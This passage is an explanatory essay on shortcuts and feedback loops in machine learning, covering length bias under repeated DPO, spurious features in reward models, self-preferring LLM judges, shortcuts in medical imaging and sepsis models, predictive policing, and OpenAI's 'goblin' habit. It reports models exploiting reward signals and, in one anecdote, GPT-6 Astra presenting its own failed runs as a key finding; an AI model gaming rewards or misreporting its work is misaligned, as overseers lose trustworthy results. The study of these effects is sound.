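Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training assigns an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the difference into a probability. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

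Both ratios are 1 at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends on which answer was preferred but not on why, so an answer preferred for its length has the same effect as one preferred for its accuracy.

If the judge's choices follow a reward $R$, both methods aim for the same result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write as

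$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a short or a long version of the same answer, and the judge picks the long one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a round of training to the optimum makes 60% of the answers long. If the updated model becomes the reference after each round, every further round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, and the share of long answers reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the share stays at 60% however many rounds follow. A smaller $\beta$ makes each round shift the share further. At 0.1, a common setting, a single round of training to the optimum would already reach 98%.

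### Growing answers

Ren and colleagues tested whether repeated DPO makes answers longer. They trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels. At every step, the current model wrote several answers, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the current model on the best and the worst. They count each update as a round, so their run had about 6,000 rounds, each far smaller than a round in the retraining experiments.

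The DPO model's answers grew longer as training went on, and became much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF or with *supervised fine-tuning*, which imitates example answers. GPT-4 also judged the DPO model's answers more helpful than the fine-tuned model's more and more often.

The researchers then added a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that the judge was laconic and preferred concise answers. Answer length grew more slowly, and the win rate stayed high. When they asked for very short answers, helpfulness fell significantly, presumably because few answers can be both very short and helpful.

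The changes to the judge's prompt are good evidence that the judge's preferences affected length. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence that repetition caused the growth in length. Ren and colleagues treat RLHF as a method without repeated self-training, but RLHF normally trains on new answers from the current model too. It also differs from their DPO set-up in its judge and loss. GPT-4 may favour long answers, which would inflate the win rate.

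Other experiments used fewer and larger rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's after three rounds without a length penalty. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO-trained model to judge its own answers, scoring them with the term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can be computed for any answer. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so any length bias from the first round affected the training data for the second. Subtracting 0.023 from the score for each character brought the average difference to −21 characters.

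Penalties don't always work this well. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a penalty on the reward reduced the average length only from 1,709 to 1,689, and one in the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. The loss itself may also contribute to the problem, because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can produce larger differences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SamPO, which counters this by sampling tokens from the longer answer to balance the two sums.

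### When a longer answer is better

Length is not always a spurious feature. For example, advice on treating a burn is longer and better if it also explains when to see a doctor. The shortcut is to reward extra words that add nothing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) likewise note that length bias is hard to explain as just a spurious correlation, because the amount of information in an answer also matters.

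*Length-controlled evaluation* is meant to separate the two. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used chatbot test, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. AdapAlpaca compares answers with reference answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used AdapAlpaca to test Tülu 2, a family of open models. The table shows the increase in win rate from DPO, in percentage points.

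| Model size | Ordinary AlpacaEval | Similar lengths (AdapAlpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained, so DPO had improved more than length.

Length control can also hide some of a model's improvement if the model got better by adding necessary information. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on a simpler rule based on model size. The first model did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, which the researchers attribute to the length correction, but it isn't clear from the score whether the extra text was padding.

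### Spurious features in current reward models

Fein's team tested five reward models, including one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. For each school maths question, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier correct answer. The wordier answers averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank both correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

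None of the five models did. An older model favoured the wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers.

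The direction of length bias can depend on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, was among those that penalised wordy maths answers, but its scores rose with length on RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of task (rank correlation 0.27). Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

Fein and colleagues found several other biases:

- Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
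- When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion.
- Every model's scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, with some between 0.2 and 0.4.

The researchers reduced the reward model's biases about length, position and hedging by removing one direction from its internal activity. When each reward model chose the best of 64 maths answers, removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

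Removing one bias during training can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy.

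Lamparth's team conclude that the model had switched to another feature that the reward model scores highly. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since hedges add words and a strong length penalty discourages them directly. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have missed the problem. The team reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found too little reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution for any of them.

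Benchmarks may not reveal these biases, because they can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* searched RewardBench2 for simple patterns that predict which answer is preferred. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, mostly in the rejected answers. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly. This search examined only the data, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses these cues.

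### Judges that favour their own answers

When a model judges its own answers, it may reward its own mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this without training the models. Six models repeatedly criticised and revised their own work, accepting a revision only if they gave it a higher score. A graduate student also rated three of the models' outputs for 50 translations from Yoruba, on a 25-point scale. After ten revisions, the translations had not measurably improved, but GPT-4's overestimate of its own translations had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

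Selection alone could produce some of this growth. If a model's scores contain random errors, a revision is more likely to pass when the model overrates it, so overestimates accumulate even without favouritism. Xu and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish a model that favours its own work from one that scores all work leniently.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate self-preference from poor judgement. They took cases in which a judge had written the worse of two answers and measured how often it chose its own. Then they replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, the problem is poor judgement, not self-preference. Poor judgement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. On AlpacaEval, for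 example, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, but 4.9 percentage points of this remained after the control. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

Results for newer judges are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than those of others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounders. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The judges favoured answers from models in their own family by about as much, possibly because those models share standards and blind spots. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly weakened the effect, so it didn't depend on their being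 told the author.

Greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more advanced models were no less biased and sometimes more so. Strong models also still make mistakes that a judge could miss. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own error. It ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

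In repeated training, a judge that fails to detect its own mistakes rewards them, as does a judge that favors its own style. The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the author's name doesn't help when the judge and the author miss the same mistakes. That problem requires a judge that makes different mistakes or a check against known answers.

### Human selection of generated data

People can also act as the judge, for example when users of an image generator choose their favourite of several pictures and the developer trains the next model on their choices. If $r(x)$ is the reward that users get from output $x$, and they choose from a large number of outputs, the next model's distribution is

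$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the same update as in the DPO example with $\beta = 1$ and a new reference model each round. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward. The users' preferences determine the result here, whereas the learners' prior determined it in Griffiths and Kalish's chains of samplers. If users reward a spurious feature, the loop will favour outputs that have it.

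Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens if some of the people choosing outputs are careless or hostile, such as users paid by a competitor. They proved that the average reward for genuine users still rises if the two groups' rewards are positively correlated, but this isn't guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

The loop can still succeed in that case. Suppose genuine users favour accurate pictures by two to one and hostile users favour inaccurate ones by two to one. By Wei and Zhang's formula, accurate pictures take over completely if hostile users make at most a third of the choices. Accurate pictures settle at 80% if hostile users make 40% of the choices, and at 50% if they make half.

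Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, though it does limit the damage. All else being equal, their bound on the possible loss of reward is five times smaller when half the training data are real than when a tenth are.

Even honest selection can backfire when models train on each other's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two such models in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Suppose users of a captioning model choose captions that are one unit more accurate but one unit less detailed. An image generator trains on these captions, and the captioning model then learns from its images. If each lost unit of detail causes a loss of 1.5 units of accuracy, the captions end up half a unit less accurate than before. The paper's own numerical example has the same net effect, but with its numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from the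 predicted resting point instead of towards it.

Their experiment with image generators is better evidence. It used a formula to simulate users, with one model's users preferring warm colours and the other's preferring cool ones. The researchers raised the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This increased the reward for that model's users when at most 30% of the generated images in its training data came from the other model. With a larger share from the other model, more selection reduced the reward, because many of the selected images came from a model trained towards the opposite taste.

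Selection can fail to help even when preferences don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues also trained a summarising model and a paraphrasing model entirely on each other's data. Each model got better at the other's kind of text but hardly changed on its own task.

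## Observations of deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the cue, the training data or the judge. They control much less in a hospital or company, and often look for a shortcut only after a model has done worse than expected. The best-known medical cases involve a single round of learning, and some of the models were built for research and never used on patients.

### Hospital markers, surgical ink and COVID-19

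In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured its performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

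The hospital itself was a cue for pneumonia, which appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the NIH ones. A second network correctly identified which of these two hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also differed between hospitals. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

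The model did about as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as it did within its own hospitals, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 for NIH patients alone. The pooled AUC of 0.931 was higher because roughly three quarters of its comparisons were between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, which the model could rank correctly just by identifying the hospital.

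A further experiment is better evidence that the cue did harm. Zech's team built training sets with the same size and overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

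*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas. Each lesion was photographed with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58 out of 107. It also detected all 23 melanomas with ink, compared with 22 without, because the ink generally raised its melanoma scores.

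The lesions were the same in both sets, so the ink almost certainly caused the change. The researchers suggest that in the training images, ink appeared next to melanomas more often than next to moles, but they didn't confirm this. Cropping the pictures to the lesion reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the unmarked pictures, so other features of the surrounding skin may also have misled the network.

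During the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved this result.

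The researchers also swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. This multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Datasets without these differences may still contain other cues. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models on positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region, the models still did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

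Newer medical models can also pick up cues from equipment. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) examined ECGFounder, a large model for heart recordings, using data from two devices at one site. About 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. A classifier built on ECGFounder's features relied on signs of which device had made the recording. The same test found no such reliance for a pair of devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated.

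### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

A test at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the cue the model relies on no longer predicts the disease there. DeGrave's team found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training and new hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the test.

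Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray and gives models a shortcut for detecting the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an older network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Patients with drains have usually been diagnosed already. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on drains could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

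The Epic Sepsis Model, used by hundreds of US hospitals, had a similar weakness. It runs inside Epic Systems' medical records software and estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, from 2018, counted antibiotics among its predictors. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion.

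Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from ordinary data leakage, where a model gets information from the future. The antibiotic order is in the record when the model makes its prediction, but it won't be there for a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed. They cite an evaluation in which the first version's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning.

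The difference between 0.62 and 0.47 doesn't measure the shortcut exactly, because the 0.47 covers earlier predictions and a different mix of patients. But alerts from this version were also often late. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, its alerts in two county emergency departments in 2023 came a median of zero minutes before sepsis began.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems that used it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors having already noticed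 the sepsis. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84.

The second version still has weaknesses:

- According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its inputs still include medication and procedures, which can reflect what doctors already suspect.
- The AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 counts each hospital visit once. When Wong's team judged every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86.
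- At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients Wong's team counted as alerts had sepsis.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

A fall in accuracy after deployment doesn't prove that a system relies on a shortcut. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated a product that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The product found 86.8% of the clots, compared with 94.9% in the manufacturer's submission to the US regulator, but correctly cleared 99.1% of the scans without clots, compared with 90.1%. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm could explain both changes. The researchers couldn't confirm that the hospitals were running the version that the regulator had assessed.

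### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Unlike the sepsis model, which used traces of other people's decisions, some systems learn from data shaped by their own decisions. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers record go back into the software. A neighbourhood can therefore have many records because it has a lot of crime or because it has a lot of police.

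In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day, the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

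If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols that go to A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The software never detects that the crime rates are equal, because chance early on determines where it sends patrols. With more balls at the start, the share tends to stay closer to its starting value, whether or not that value was right.

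If the crime rates differ, the model predicts a takeover. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of balls. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{\lambda_A n_A}{\lambda_A n_A + \lambda_B n_B}$$

If areas A and B have crime rates of 10% and 11% and get equal patrols, A produces 47.6% of the new records, which is its true share of crime. If A then gets 47.6% of the patrols, it produces only 45.2% of the new records, because the difference in crime now affects both where officers go and what they find. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols.

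The final takeover can be very slow. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would need more than 300 billion recorded crimes before A's share fell to 10%. When the rates are this close, early luck matters far more in practice than the takeover. Larger differences in the rates speed up the takeover, and so does software that discards old records, since new ones then carry more weight.

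Crime reports from residents act like fresh real data in a chain of models, because they come in regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, the first of which had 56.7% of the crime. When only officers' own records were used to assign patrols, nearly all of them went to the first area. If residents' reports count as much as officers' records and reflect true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the first area about 60% of patrols, much closer to its share of crime. Real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so this estimate is probably too optimistic.

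They also proposed a correction that needs no change to the software. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the crime records from A and 10% of those from B. With equal crime rates, 100 patrols would find about nine crimes in A and one in B, and about 0.9 records from each would remain. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares.

The study uses very little field data. The starting numbers of balls in its urn model came from Oakland's police records, and the "true" crime rates were estimates of drug use based partly on a national health survey. Everything after the first day was simulated, including 300 one-year runs with a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program. In those runs, patrols varied widely and didn't settle at the correct shares. The study shows that a feedback loop can occur under generous assumptions, but it doesn't measure one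 in any city.

Recommender systems can have the same gap in their data, because nobody can click on a video the system never shows. Suppose a simple recommender chooses between two equally good videos in proportion to their past clicks. If each starts with one click, the urn model applies directly, and one video could end up with 90% of the recommendations by luck. Real recommenders use much more information than this, so the example shows how the mechanism works but not how strong it is in any actual service. Ensign and colleagues make a similar point about hiring and lending, where a company learns how people perform only if it accepts them.

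### Has a shortcut grown from one deployed model to the next?

To establish that a shortcut passed from one deployed model to the next, a researcher would have to measure it in several successive models, know what each had trained on, and have a comparison model that had never learned from the earlier ones' output. These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of a language model's training text came from earlier models, or how much of that text the developer filtered out. A new version may also differ from the previous one in design, data and users all at once.

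The two versions of the Epic model illustrate the difficulty. All four health systems in Wong's study had used alerts from the first version, and their copies of the second were trained on past patient records. If those records date from the period of the alerts, the first version could have influenced them. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis requires. But the shortcut seems weaker in the second version, and Epic had changed both the type of model and its training. Sepsis rates stayed about the same when the second version replaced the first, but this can't show the effect of the alerts because they were in use during both periods.

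No published field study seems to isolate a shortcut that grew across successive models. The strongest candidate appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces a verbal habit of ChatGPT over several versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Its use rose again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The company found a likely source in its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Answers in this style made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent as in other answers. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward signal for the style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The signal was meant to reward playful language, and creature words were apparently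 an easy way to score well, as length can be with other reward models.

The habit also spread beyond the style that had earned the reward. As creature words became more common during training in answers written with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. This is fairly good evidence that training on one kind of answer changed the model's other answers.

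The evidence for inheritance between models is weaker. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model writes answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" during reinforcement learning, some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then uses the words even more. Its staff found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers.

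Those examples could have passed the habit on, but each model could also have learned it separately from the same reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may have included both the faulty reward and the old answers. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words, so both possible causes changed at once. A test could separate them by training two copies of the same model without the reward and removing the old answers from only one copy's data. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test.
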